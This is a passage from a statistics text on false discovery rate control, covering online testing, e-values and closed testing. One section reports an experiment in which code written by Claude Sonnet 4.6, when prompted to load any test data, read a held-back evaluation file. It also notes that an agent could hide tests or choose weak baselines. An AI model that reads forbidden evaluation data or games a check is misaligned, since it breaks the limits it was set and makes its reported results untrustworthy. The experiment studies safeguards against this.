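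The proportion of discoveries that are false varies between datasets because correlated noise can be more or less spread out than the theory assumes. When it is more spread out, too many true null hypotheses get small p-values. This also lengthens the list of discoveries, which moves the BH cut-off to larger p-values, where the surplus is proportionally smaller. False discoveries and total discoveries therefore tend to rise and fall together, which keeps the average proportion stable. Sun calculates that typical correlations of about 0.1 shift this average by only about 1% of its nominal value, but that the proportion in single analyses has a standard deviation of about 60% of that value.

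Even a long list of discoveries can contain a much larger proportion of false ones than the FDR bound. *On the Benjamini–Hochberg method* (Ferreira and Zwinderman, 2006) gives a rule of thumb that if an analyst runs many tests and rejects a substantial share of them, such as a tenth, the actual false proportion is practically equal to the FDR. This rule can fail when the tests are strongly correlated. In a leukaemia dataset with 7,128 genes, BH at 0.10 made 1,579 discoveries, or 22% of the tests. Sun used cashr to estimate how spread out the noise was, and concluded that true null hypotheses fell below the cut-off 6.6 times as often as they should. With an estimated 81% of null hypotheses true, the false proportion would be 0.10 × 0.81 × 6.6, or about 54%.

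No one knows the true proportion for the leukaemia data. On the 1,000 liver datasets, where Sun knew the true proportion, the estimates correlated with it at 0.96 but averaged 11.6% instead of 8.0%. The estimate is therefore useful as a warning, but it is probably too high.

A simpler check for generated tests is to run the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure on null datasets, which contain no real effects, and count the discoveries, all of which are false. If most null datasets give none and a few give hundreds, a long list of discoveries from the real data is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

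### Using relations between hypotheses

Using relations between hypotheses can also increase power. If many genes that interact with a certain gene differ between two types of tumour, that gene probably differs too. BH does not use this information, so it makes the same decision for any two hypotheses with equal p-values.

Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Controlling False Discovery in Arbitrarily Structured Hypothesis Spaces via Reproducing Kernels*, use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two hypotheses are. Each hypothesis x has its own prior probability π(x) that the null hypothesis is true. The method chooses these probabilities to fit the observed p-values, with a penalty if similar hypotheses get very different ones. It then calculates the probability that the null hypothesis is true given the p-value:

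π(x)f₀(p) / [π(x)f₀(p) + (1 − π(x))f₁(p)].

Here f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of p-values for true null hypotheses and for real effects. Suppose a p-value is nine times as likely under a real effect as under the null hypothesis. If π(x) is 0.9, the null hypothesis still has a 50% chance of being true. If the neighbouring results have lowered π(x) to 0.3, the chance is 4.5%.

One of Perets and Mannor's two decision rules keeps only hypotheses for which π(x) is at most the target FDR. It then rejects as many of these as it can while the rejected hypotheses' average probability of being null, calculated without the neighbours' information, stays at or below the target.

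The other rule calculates a score from each p-value and a mirror score from 1 − p. For a true null hypothesis the two are equally likely to be the low one, so the number of low mirror scores estimates the number of false discoveries. The rule picks the loosest cut-off at which

(1 + number of mirror scores at or below the cut-off) / (number of real scores at or below it) ≤ α.

On ten datasets with real structure and simulated p-values, the mirror rule had higher power than every competing method, with an average FDR of 2.3% against a target of 10%. In a comparison of 3,000 genes between tumour types, it detected 84% of the labelled real effects, while BH detected 64%. Both had false discovery proportions of about 6%. The gene result probably makes the method look better than it is, because the labels were based on membership of known biological pathways and the kernel came from a network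 of protein interactions, where genes in the same pathway tend to be close together.

Hypotheses that overlap because they use the same records are also a problem. Perets and Mannor do not require positive regression dependence, but the mirror rule needs p and 1 − p to be equally likely for each true null, whatever the other p-values are. The 1,000 identical tests violate this condition. Whenever their shared p-value is below 0.5, every real score is lower than every mirror score, so the rule estimates at most one false discovery in 1,000 and rejects every hypothesis. This happens half the time, so the rule's FDR is 50%, like that of Storey's method. Analysts whose searches produce many near-copies of a rule should merge them before using either method.

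### Choosing α

The mathematics does not favour a particular α. The 0.05 cut-off is a convention from single tests, where it limits a different kind of error. Analysts often use 0.05 or 0.10, and some use both. *A taxon-specific measurement of disruption in a multi-modal study*, which looked for bacterial changes that precede HIV infection, labels findings with q below 0.05 "significant" and those between 0.05 and 0.10 "suggestive". Because the variables were correlated, the study also required p-values below 0.01, a filter that the BH theorem does not cover.

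For exploratory work, the cost of following up a finding is a better basis for choosing the cut-off. If checking a finding costs $1,000 and a real one is worth $5,000, checking the whole list pays for itself on average if fewer than 80% of the findings are false. But this is an average over the list, and the findings that a looser α adds are more likely than average to be false.

Raising the level α at which the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure controls the false discovery rate can add discoveries that are much more likely to be false than the earlier ones. *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control* (Gao, 2026) reanalyses breast-cancer data that compare the activity of 3,170 genes in seven tumours with BRCA1 mutations and eight with BRCA2 mutations. BH finds no genes at α = 0.05, 51 at about 0.22 and nearly 200 at 0.50. If the proportion of false discoveries equalled α, about 11 of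 the 51 genes would be false, and about 100 of the 200. About 60% of the genes added by raising α from 0.22 to 0.50 would therefore be false, compared with 22% of the first 51.

### Why α must not depend on the results

A laboratory with the capacity to check about 50 genes would naturally choose the list of 51 and report an FDR of 22%. Gao warns that the FDR is then not guaranteed to be at or below 22%, because the analyst chose α using the same p-values that BH then tested. The same problem would arise with the ten p-values above if the analyst raised α from 0.05 to 0.052 to gain a sixth discovery.

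Gao gives a simple counterexample. Suppose every null hypothesis is true and the tests are independent. The analyst raises α until BH makes its first discovery, then reports that α. Every analysis then has at least one discovery, and all the discoveries are false, so the false discovery proportion is always 100%. The reported α is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one analyst in twenty will report an FDR of 5% or less for a list that is entirely false.

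With α fixed at 0.05, the analyses without any discoveries would have kept the average at 5%. Raising α until something appears removes them.

### Targeting a number of discoveries

Gao's procedure lets the analyst aim for K discoveries and still obtain a valid FDR level. The analyst fixes K and a range of acceptable levels in advance, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate B random numbers between 0 and 1 to serve as artificial p-values for true null hypotheses. The default is B = m.
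2. Mix them with the m real p-values and hide which are which.
3. Find the smallest threshold t at which the number of pooled values at or below t, minus the expected number of artificial ones, Bt, reaches K.
4. Set the FDR level to (m/K) × (1 + Bt)/(B + 1), or to the nearest end of the acceptable range if it falls outside.
5. Reveal the labels. Give each hypothesis a new p-value, (1 + number of artificial values at or below its real p-value)/(B + 1), and run BH on these at the chosen level.

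The choice of level uses only the unlabelled pool. If a null hypothesis is true, its p-value is interchangeable with the artificial ones, so the pool does not reveal which of them is real. The labels therefore still provide new evidence for the test. Gao proves that when the p-values are independent, the average false discovery proportion among all analyses that report a given level is at most that level.

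For the breast-cancer data, Gao set K = 50 and a maximum level of 0.50. The threshold t was about 0.0034, at which about 11 artificial values are expected. The level was therefore about (1 + 11)/50 = 0.24, and BH made 64 discoveries. Two methods that use e-values, an alternative measure of evidence, made no discoveries even at 0.50. One method that bounds the false discovery proportion for every possible cut-off at once found 28 genes at 0.50, and another found none.

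In simulations with 1,000 tests, 200 real effects and a target of 100 discoveries, the procedure made 103 on average at a mean level of 0.167. Choosing the level from a second, independent dataset gave 100 discoveries at a level of 0.156, so hiding the labels worsened the results only slightly.

The proof requires independent p-values, but gene measurements are often correlated, so the reported 24% for the breast-cancer list is not a strict guarantee. The same problem arises when generated hypotheses overlap. The artificial values are also random, and another set would give a somewhat different level and list. To avoid selecting among these results, the analyst has to fix the random seed beforehand and accept the first result.

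## Testing when each hypothesis depends on earlier results

An automated research system often uses the result of one test to choose the next hypothesis. Such a search never has a final list of tests, which BH needs because its thresholds depend on the total number of tests and on all of their p-values.

Rerunning BH after every test does not solve the problem. Suppose one of the first five p-values is 0.008 and the others are large. At α = 0.05 the cut-off for a single discovery is 0.05/5 = 0.01, so BH makes a discovery. After five more tests with large p-values, the cut-off is 0.005 and the discovery disappears, perhaps after someone has acted on it. Stopping at the first discovery is worse. If every null hypothesis is true, a program that does this has at least a 31% chance of making a false discovery within 1,000 independent tests. A single BH analysis of all 1,000 tests would have a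 5% chance of producing any false discoveries.

*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for deciding on each hypothesis as its p-value arrives, without knowing how many tests will follow. The simplest is alpha-spending, which fixes a series of thresholds that add up to α. It controls the FWER however the tests are related. But the thresholds in an endless series must shrink towards zero to have a finite sum, so late hypotheses have almost no chance of being rejected.

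### A budget that discoveries refill

*α‐investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) describes a method in which each discovery increases the budget for further tests. The program starts with a budget called alpha-wealth. For each hypothesis, it risks an amount φ of this wealth and tests at a threshold of φ/(1 + φ). If the test makes a discovery, the program keeps φ and gains α. Otherwise, it loses φ. For example, with α = 0.05, a program with a wealth of 0.05 might risk 0.01 to test at a threshold of 0.0099. A discovery would raise its wealth to 0.10, and a failure would lower it to 0.04.

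The reward is compatible with FDR control because the FDR is the expected proportion of discoveries that are false. Each discovery enlarges the denominator, which leaves room for more expected false discoveries in the numerator.

Alpha-investing controls the marginal false discovery rate (mFDR), the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. This is a weaker guarantee than FDR control. For example, if a procedure makes only one false discovery in each of half the analyses and only 99 true discoveries in each of the rest, its mFDR is 0.5/50 = 1%, but its FDR is 50%.

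*Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) introduced a family of rules called LORD that can control the FDR itself. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, improved it to LORD++ by paying larger rewards. LORD++ needs a starting wealth W₀, usually α/2, and a decreasing series of positive weights γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to 1. The threshold for test t is

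α_t = W₀γ_t + (α − W₀)γ_(t−τ₁) + α × [γ_(t−τ₂) + γ_(t−τ₃) + …],

where τ₁, τ₂, … are the positions of the discoveries made before test t. Each discovery earns a reward, and the weights spread that reward over the tests that follow. The first discovery earns only α − W₀. The FDP divides by max(R, 1), which is 1 whether there are no discoveries or one, so the starting wealth and the first reward together cannot exceed α.

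The weights γ_j = 1/(j(j + 1)), which are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, are easy to use by hand. With α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.025, a run of six tests could go as follows:

| Test | P-value | From starting wealth | From earlier discoveries | Threshold | Discovery? | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.0125 | no | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0042 | 0 | 0.0042 | yes | 0.0333 |
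| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0021 | 0.0125 | 0.0146 | yes | 0.0687 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.0012 | 0.0292 | 0.0304 | no | 0.0383 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.0008 | 0.0104 | 0.0112 | no | 0.0271 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.0006 | 0.0054 | 0.0060 | yes | 0.0711 |

The significance level for test 4 is the sum of 0.025 × 1/20 from the starting wealth, 0.025 × 1/6 from the discovery two tests earlier, and 0.05 × 1/2 from the discovery one test earlier.

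The thresholds in the table add up to 0.079. That sum is an upper limit on the expected number of false discoveries, because the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is no larger than its threshold. Dividing it by the three discoveries gives an estimated false discovery proportion of 2.6%. LORD++ keeps this estimate at or below α after every test. BH limits the same kind of estimate when it chooses its cut-off.

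The order of the tests can determine whether LORD++ makes any discoveries. If tests 2 and 3 in the table are swapped, the p-value of 0.012 is above its threshold of 0.0042, and the p-value of 0.003 is then above its threshold of 0.0021. With no rewards, the thresholds keep falling and the run ends without any discoveries. BH would make three discoveries in either order. A program that uses LORD++ should therefore test its most promising hypotheses first, choosing them with data that the tests will not use.

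### Validity given the past

LORD++ controls the mFDR if every true null hypothesis satisfies

P(P_t ≤ α_t, given all earlier decisions) ≤ α_t.

The proof of FDR control requires stronger assumptions. The p-values of true null hypotheses must be independent of one another and of the remaining p-values, and an extra earlier discovery must never lower a later threshold. LORD++ meets this second condition. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the FDR guarantee to a form of positive dependence between nearby tests.

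Conditional validity allows some reuse of data. Robertson and colleagues point out that a program may test the same p-value again later, when it has more wealth, if the first test revealed only that the p-value failed. Suppose a p-value failed at 0.01 and the program tests it again at 0.03. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.01 and 1, so the probability that it passes is 0.02/0.99 ≈ 2.0%, which is within the permitted 3%.

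But a research program normally gets much more information than pass or fail. Suppose it tests 100 unrelated noise variables against an outcome, all on the same 10,000 records. Nearly all the tests fail, but the results also show whether each correlation is positive or negative. The program then reverses the variables with negative correlations, adds all 100 together and tests the total as hypothesis 101. Each correlation is on average 0.8 standard errors from zero, and all are positive after the reversals. The total's correlation is therefore about 100 × 0.8/√100 = 8 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁵.

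With the weights used above, the threshold for test 101 is 0.0000024 if there have been no discoveries. The false hypothesis passes almost every time, so the FDR is close to 100% even though the program has counted every test against its budget correctly. On fresh records, the same total would have a 0.00024% chance of passing. Dwork and colleagues' noise classifier overfitted the held-back data in the same way.

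Shared databases have this problem on a larger scale, because many teams test overlapping data and may choose their questions after reading one another's results. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) proposes managing such databases to control false discoveries across all users. Robertson and colleagues consider public repositories the hardest setting for online methods, since overlapping data can make p-values depend on one another in any way.

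### What online testing costs

The largest real example that Robertson and colleagues report has 172,328 tests from an international project that disables mouse genes one at a time. They processed the p-values in date order, asking whether each gene affects a trait and whether that effect differs between the sexes:

| Method | Gene affects trait | Effect differs by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | 795 | 60 |
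| Fixed threshold of 0.0001 | 4,158 | 969 |
| LORD++ | 8,517 | 1,193 |
| ADDIS | 12,558 | 1,713 |
| SAFFRON | 14,268 | 1,705 |
| BH, using all the p-values at once | 12,907 | 2,084 |
| No correction | 35,575 | 20,887 |

SAFFRON and ADDIS are related to LORD++. SAFFRON estimates the share of true null hypotheses from the p-values, much as Storey's method does, and doesn't reduce its wealth for tests with a p-value below a limit such as 0.5. To compensate, it starts with less wealth and adds less after each rejection. ADDIS also ignores very large p-values, which helps when the tests are conservative.

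Nobody knows how many of the mouse findings are false. The p-values are not independent, so the FDR theorems do not strictly apply to any of the three online methods here. LORD++ is the safest of the three when tests overlap. Its error rate stayed within the target in simulations with correlations of plus or minus 0.5, whereas SAFFRON's exceeded it in some.

Online methods do much worse when there are few tests. Robertson and colleagues recommend them mainly for more than about 1,000 tests. In their analysis of seven treatments from a prostate-cancer trial, BH yielded two discoveries and the online method LORD++ yielded none.

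Ramdas and colleagues named two problems that can occur in long runs. "Alpha-death" follows a long series of tests without discoveries. With the standard weights and no discoveries, the LORD++ threshold for the thousandth test is about 0.000001, so only an extremely strong effect can produce a discovery and raise the threshold again. In "piggybacking", a program uses up wealth accumulated from earlier discoveries on a series of false ones.

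By-products of a real effect make piggybacking easy. A program that confirms 95 versions of one effect, each on fresh data, gains about 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 in rewards. That would be enough for 95 tests of worthless hypotheses at a threshold of 0.05, which would produce about five false discoveries. As with BH, counting every version as a discovery would hide how many of the distinct findings are false. Ramdas and colleagues propose an error rate that gives recent discoveries more weight, which would expose a late run of false findings. Merging the versions before testing is a more direct remedy.

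A program that can wait a little should test in batches. Robertson and colleagues describe methods that apply the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure within each batch and carry the error budget from one batch to the next. These methods have more power than testing one hypothesis at a time, and they suit a system that proposes, for example, 50 hypotheses per round.

### E-values as the winnings from a bet

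A program may also collect more data on a promising hypothesis, then decide whether to continue. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds.

For a coin, the gambler might choose a bet that multiplies the money by 1.6 after each head and by 0.4 after each tail. The average multiplier for a fair coin is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1, so the gambler expects no profit. Nine heads and one tail turn $1 into 1.6⁹ × 0.4 = $27.49. The probability of ending with $20 or more with a fair coin is at most 1/20, since otherwise the average final amount would exceed $1. We can therefore reject a single null hypothesis at level α when its e-value is at least 1/α.

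E-values from successive batches of fresh data can be multiplied. After the first batch, the gambler holds e₁ dollars and stakes them all on the second, ending with e₁ × e₂ dollars. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of e₂ is at most 1 whatever happened in the first batch, so the expected value of e₁ × e₂ is also at most 1. The gambler can therefore choose the second bet after seeing the first result and can stop at any time. The product of two p-values is not a valid p-value, because when the p-values are independent and both null hypotheses are true, it falls below 0.05 about 20% of the time.

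When two e-values come from the same data, their product may not be an e-value, because its expected value under the null hypothesis can exceed 1. For example, a bet that pays $20 with probability 1/20 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $1, but multiplying the same win by itself gives $400 with probability 1/20, an expected value of $20. The average of e-values is always an e-value, because its expected value is the average of theirs, however they depend on one another.

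An analyst who has only p-values can convert each one with

e = κp^(κ−1),

for a κ between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. The area under this curve from p = 0 to p = 1 is exactly 1, so the expected value is 1 when the null hypothesis is true and p is evenly spread. With κ = 0.5 the formula becomes 0.5/√p, and a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50.

### BH with e-values

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted BH to this kind of evidence. Their e-BH procedure sorts K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which

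k × e[k] / K ≥ 1/α,

and rejects the null hypotheses with the k largest e-values. Here e[k] is the k-th largest. The procedure controls the FDR at α under any dependence between the e-values, with no correction factor.

Wang gives a short proof. If e-BH makes r discoveries, each has an e-value of at least K/(αr). A false discovery adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion, and 1/r is at most α/K times its e-value. The e-value of a true null hypothesis has an expected value of at most 1, so each true null hypothesis adds at most α/K to the FDR. With K₀ true null hypotheses, the FDR is at most αK₀/K. The proof only adds expected values, so it holds however the e-values depend on each other.

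Converting p-values to e-values is expensive. The table shows what each of k equally strong hypotheses needs when K = 20, α = 0.1 and κ = 0.5:

| Discoveries, k | E-value needed | P-value needed for e-BH | P-value needed for BH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.00000625 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.000625 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |

A lone discovery needs a p-value 800 times smaller than it would under BH. A smaller κ gives more weight to very small p-values. With κ = 0.1, a lone discovery needs a p-value of about 0.0002. But an uninformative batch with a p-value of 0.5 then cuts the accumulated evidence to 19% of its previous value, compared with 71% for κ = 0.5.

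Bonferroni's correction also works under any dependence, and its threshold here is 0.005. Converting final p-values to e-values is therefore a poor choice when the analyst expects only a few discoveries. E-values are more useful when evidence builds up over several batches of data. If four fresh batches each give a p-value of 0.01, each converts to an e-value of 5, and their product is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, well above the 200 needed for a single discovery. The program can decide how much data to collect for each hypothesis based on the results so far. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that e-BH still controls the FDR when the program stops at a time that depends on the data.

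"Any dependence" means that the e-values can be related in any way, provided each one is valid. It does not cover a hypothesis that the program built from the same data used to test it. For example, the total of 100 reversed noise variables would get a converted e-value of over ten million.

The analyst also has to fix K, or an upper limit on it, before starting. If the analyst allows for 100 hypotheses but tests only 20, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 1,000 instead of 200. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCO, a method that removes the need to fix K in advance by restricting how the search uses its results.

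Versions of e-BH also exist for endless streams of tests. *e-GAI* (2025) controls the FDR online with dependent e-values, but discoveries cannot add to its error budget. Complex correlations make it hard to calculate how much a false discovery would affect later tests.

### The closure principle

Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, found a single rule that underlies every procedure with FDR control. The analyst needs an e-value e_S for each set S of hypotheses, measuring the evidence against the claim that all the null hypotheses in S are true. A list of discoveries R is acceptable if, for every S,

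e_S ≥ (share of R that lies in S) / α.

One of these sets, N, contains exactly the true null hypotheses. The fraction of R that lies in N is the actual false discovery proportion, so that proportion is at most α × e_N, and its expected value is at most α. The analyst does not have to know which set is N, because the condition holds for all of them. Xu and colleagues also prove that every procedure with FDR control has this form for some choice of e-values.

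Applied to e-BH, the principle yields extra discoveries at no cost in error control. Take two hypotheses with e-values of 15 and 5, and α = 0.1. One discovery would need an e-value of 20 and two would need 10 each, so e-BH makes none. The closed version uses the average e-value of each set and checks whether it can reject both:

| If the true null hypotheses were | False share of the list | Evidence needed | Evidence available |
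|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 1/2 | 5 | 15 |
| Only the second | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | (15 + 5)/2 = 10 |

All three conditions hold, so both hypotheses are discoveries. The second has an e-value of only 5, too small to reject it at the 0.1 level in a single test. It still counts because, if it were the only false discovery, it would make up just half of the list.

Xu and colleagues left open whether the principle could substantially improve BH itself. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, showed that it can. Goeman's procedure, closed BH, never makes fewer discoveries than BH and is valid under the same positive dependence. For two tests, Goeman's definitions imply that closed BH adds one rule to BH, which rejects both null hypotheses if the smaller p-value is at most α/2 and the larger is at most 2α. At α = 0.05, closed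 BH makes two discoveries from p-values of 0.02 and 0.08, while BH makes only one. If only the second null hypothesis is true, its p-value is at most 0.10 with probability at most 10%. Rejecting both hypotheses then makes half the discoveries false, which contributes at most 5% to the FDR.

Both papers counted discoveries on the same standard datasets. At α = 0.05 the gains were:

| Hypotheses in dataset | Benjamini-Yekutieli | Closed version | BH | Closed BH |
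|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 50 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| 4,289 | 129 | 145 | 767 | 801 |
| 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 1,340 | 1,412 |
| 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 1,249 | 1,275 |

The gains are modest, and these closed procedures need all the results at once. A program that tests in a loop could use them on its final list if it had fixed the number of tests beforehand, but they do not replace LORD++ when the program must decide on each hypothesis before running the next test.

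### Software that enforces the budget

All of these methods assume that the program records every test. An agent that writes its own analysis code can run a test and leave it out of the count, or compare a p-value with 0.05 instead of the method's threshold. Sargsyan built a software architecture that prevents both errors. A controlling program written in Haskell provides a single function for testing hypotheses. That function runs the experiment and computes the LORD threshold from the test's position in the sequence and the positions of earlier discoveries. It then makes the decision and updates the budget, and code that skips this update does not compile.

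Sargsyan uses the older LORD rule, which pays α − W₀ for every discovery. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them describing real effects, the results at a target FDR of 5% were:

| Method | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.05 | 41% | 64% |
| LORD | 1.1% | 29% |

In an average run, the fixed threshold finds 128 of the 200 real effects along with about 90 false ones. LORD finds 58 real effects and usually at most one false one. LORD is this conservative partly because its weights reserve wealth for an endless series of tests. The standard weights for the first 10,000 tests add up to only 0.384, so a run of 2,000 leaves most of the wealth unused. That alone caps the FDR at about 0.05 × 0.384 = 1.9%. Robertson and colleagues recommend setting an upper limit on the number of tests where possible and dividing all the wealth among them, which would recover some of the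 lost power.

The simulated p-values were valid by construction. In practice, the controlling program obtains valid p-values by testing each hypothesis itself, on that hypothesis's own held-back records. The agent's code receives only the search data. This prevents the failure with the 100 noise variables, but each of m hypotheses gets only 1/m of the held-back data.

Sargsyan tried the system on five proposed improvements to a wine classifier. An earlier version had compared models with a t-test on 30 overlapping subsets of the data, treating them as independent. With this t-test, three proposals had p-values below 0.0001 and passed the LORD thresholds. With separate held-back records and a valid permutation test, the smallest p-value was 0.125 and no proposal passed. In another check with no real differences, the t-test rejected 37% of null hypotheses at the 0.05 level, and the permutation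 test rejected 4.9%.

The valid test was unlikely to detect an improvement with so few records. It randomly reverses the sign of the difference between two models on each example, so if the models differ on n examples, the p-value cannot be below 1/2ⁿ. The models must therefore differ on at least ten examples to pass the first LORD threshold of 0.00134. On a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the system detected all three real improvements and accepted neither of the two false ones.

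Sargsyan also tested whether code written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 would read the held-back file. Every prompt gave the file's location. With ordinary instructions, no program tried to read it. When the prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any test data it could find, every working program read the file, but none could do so inside a sandbox that did not contain it. The sandbox is a separate component that the controlling program does not yet use.

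Sargsyan used a computer to check proofs that the rule controls mFDR as it runs, and that it controls FDR when the thresholds do not adapt to earlier discoveries. For FDR control with adaptive thresholds, the system relies on the original written proof. These guarantees do not prevent an agent from choosing a deliberately weak baseline. A real improvement over that baseline would correctly count as a discovery, even if it had little value.

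## Selecting and reporting findings from the list

Suppose the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, with a target of 5%, returns 100 discoveries. If its assumptions hold, the target limits the average proportion of false discoveries over repeated analyses, but the number of false discoveries among these 100 could be far from five. For example, the average would be 5% if half the discoveries were false in one analysis out of ten and none were false in the other nine.

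When the false discovery rate is controlled at α, the probability that the false discovery proportion reaches γ is at most α/γ, a result that *Multiple testing* (2026) sets as an exercise. If the probability were higher, the lists that reach γ would be enough to push the average proportion above α. At α = 0.05, the chance that at least half the list is false is therefore at most 10%, but the chance that at least a fifth is false could be as high as 25%.

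In *Importance of presenting the variability of the false discovery rate control*, Lin and Lee (2015) resampled data from two genetic studies and found that the false discovery proportion varied greatly. They advise researchers to report a standard error with the FDR. When tests are strongly correlated, a single list can be even worse than in the earlier DNA methylation example. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* reports that in shuffled data on about 65 metabolites (small molecules produced by the body), BH sometimes declared up to 85% of the metabolites significant.

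BH-adjusted p-values, like q-values, depend on the rest of the list. Among ten tests, a p-value of 0.04 has an adjusted value of 0.04 if the other nine are 0.001, but 0.40 if they are 0.5.

### Picking findings from the list

The bound on the whole list does not apply to a hand-picked part of it. If 5 of 100 discoveries are false and an analyst highlights the ten most surprising, all five false ones may be among them, so half of the highlighted findings would be wrong. This is a realistic risk because false findings often conflict with existing knowledge, which makes them surprising.

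Even sorting findings by direction can cause the problem, as Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024) show for brain imaging in *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*. Suppose a search with two-sided tests finds 200 associations, of which 190 are real and positive. The other ten are false and equally likely to point either way, so about five are negative. All the negative findings are then false, even though only 5% of the whole list is. Applying BH separately to the positive and negative tests largely solves this, but it doubles the risk of a false discovery when there are no real effects. Controlling the FWER also avoids the problem, because if the whole list has no false discoveries, neither does any part of it.

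Biologists often use a chart called a volcano plot to discard significant findings with small estimated effects. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman (2021) warn in *Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots* that this can raise the FDR. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping only the smallest p-values can also raise it if the analyst decides how many to keep after seeing the results.

An analyst who knows in advance how the list will be filtered can account for the filter's effect on the false discovery rate. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) discusses disease codes arranged in a tree, from broad categories to specific diagnoses. Researchers often report only the most specific discoveries, which are more likely to be false. In one illustration, this filter raises the proportion of false discoveries from 1/6 to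 1/3.

Their method, Focused BH, picks the largest p-value cut-off t for which

m × t / (number of discoveries left after filtering) ≤ α.

For example, if 40 of 1,000 hypotheses have p-values of at most 0.002, the ratio before filtering is 1,000 × 0.002/40 = 5%. If the filter merges near-copies and leaves 20 findings, the ratio is 10%, so Focused BH needs a stricter cut-off. The method controls the FDR under positive dependence if smaller p-values never reduce the number of findings that survive the filter. Keeping one rule from each predefined group of near-copies meets this condition, so an analyst can use it to remove many by-products after testing.

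The closure principle sometimes lets the analyst choose which hypotheses to report after seeing the results. In the earlier example with e-values of 15 and 5 and α = 0.1, the analyst may report both hypotheses or only the first, but not only the second, because its e-value would have to be at least 10. Closed BH offers almost no such choice. Goeman shows that the lists it allows all have the same length and differ only by exchanging hypotheses with similar p-values.

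### Bounds for every subset at once

*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) presents a method that lets the analyst choose any set of findings and then calculate an upper limit on how many of them are false. With 95% confidence, the limits are correct for all possible sets at once, so the analyst can compare as many sets as desired before choosing one.

The limits come from closed testing, which tests every group of hypotheses as well as each one separately. The null hypothesis for a group is that all the null hypotheses in it are true. Suppose three independent tests, A, B and C, have p-values of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.07. Fisher's combination method gives a p-value for each group. For a group of two tests, this p-value is q × (1 − ln q), where q is the product of the two tests' p-values.

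| Group | P-value | At or below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | yes |
| B | 0.060 | no |
| C | 0.070 | no |
| A and B | 0.005 | yes |
| A and C | 0.006 | yes |
| B and C | 0.027 | yes |
| A, B and C | 0.003 | yes |

Closed testing rejects a group's null hypothesis only if the p-values for that group and every larger group containing it are at most 0.05. Here it rejects every group except B alone and C alone. A chosen set then contains at most as many false findings as there are members in its largest unrejected group.

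If the analyst chooses B and C, that largest group has one member, so at least one of the two effects is real, though the analyst cannot tell which from the data. If the analyst chooses all three, at least two are real. Using BH at 0.05, the analyst would discover only A.

As with the closure principle, the proof relies on the group that consists of exactly the true null hypotheses. The test of this group wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. Whenever the test does not reject it, closed testing cannot reject any smaller group within it either, so every limit is correct.

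Goeman and Solari apply the method to 16 possible side effects of a drug. The smallest p-value is 0.02, and BH makes no discoveries. Closed testing with Fisher's method finds that at least five of the ten side effects with the smallest p-values are real. If a researcher instead picks out three digestive problems from the list, with p-values of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08, the same method finds that at least one of them is real.

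These conclusions assume that the tests are independent. Goeman and Solari concede that this assumption is open to dispute, and side effects often occur together in the same patients. Simes' test, which allows some forms of positive dependence, confirms none of these conclusions. For dependent tests, *Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (2018) derives similar limits by shuffling the data.

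Choosing the set after seeing the results reduces power. If the researcher had named the three digestive problems in advance and tested only those, Fisher's method would have confirmed at least two of them. In another of Goeman and Solari's examples, an algorithm selected four of ten body measurements as predictors of body mass in 22 men. All four measurements had ordinary p-values of 0.036 or less, but closed testing could confirm only that at least one was relevant. It would have confirmed two if the researchers had chosen the four beforehand.

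*Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011) found that the method had good power for a few dozen hypotheses but lost power as the number grew into the hundreds. Computing time is also a problem, because n hypotheses form 2ⁿ − 1 groups. Beyond 20 or 30 hypotheses, the method needs tests with mathematical shortcuts.

### Overestimated effects

Even the real effects on a list usually look larger than they are. Suppose a group truly scores 2.8 points above everyone else, and the estimate of this difference is normally distributed with a standard error of 1 point. A single test at the 0.05 level has 80% power to detect the difference. The estimates that reach significance average 3.15 points, about 13% too high.

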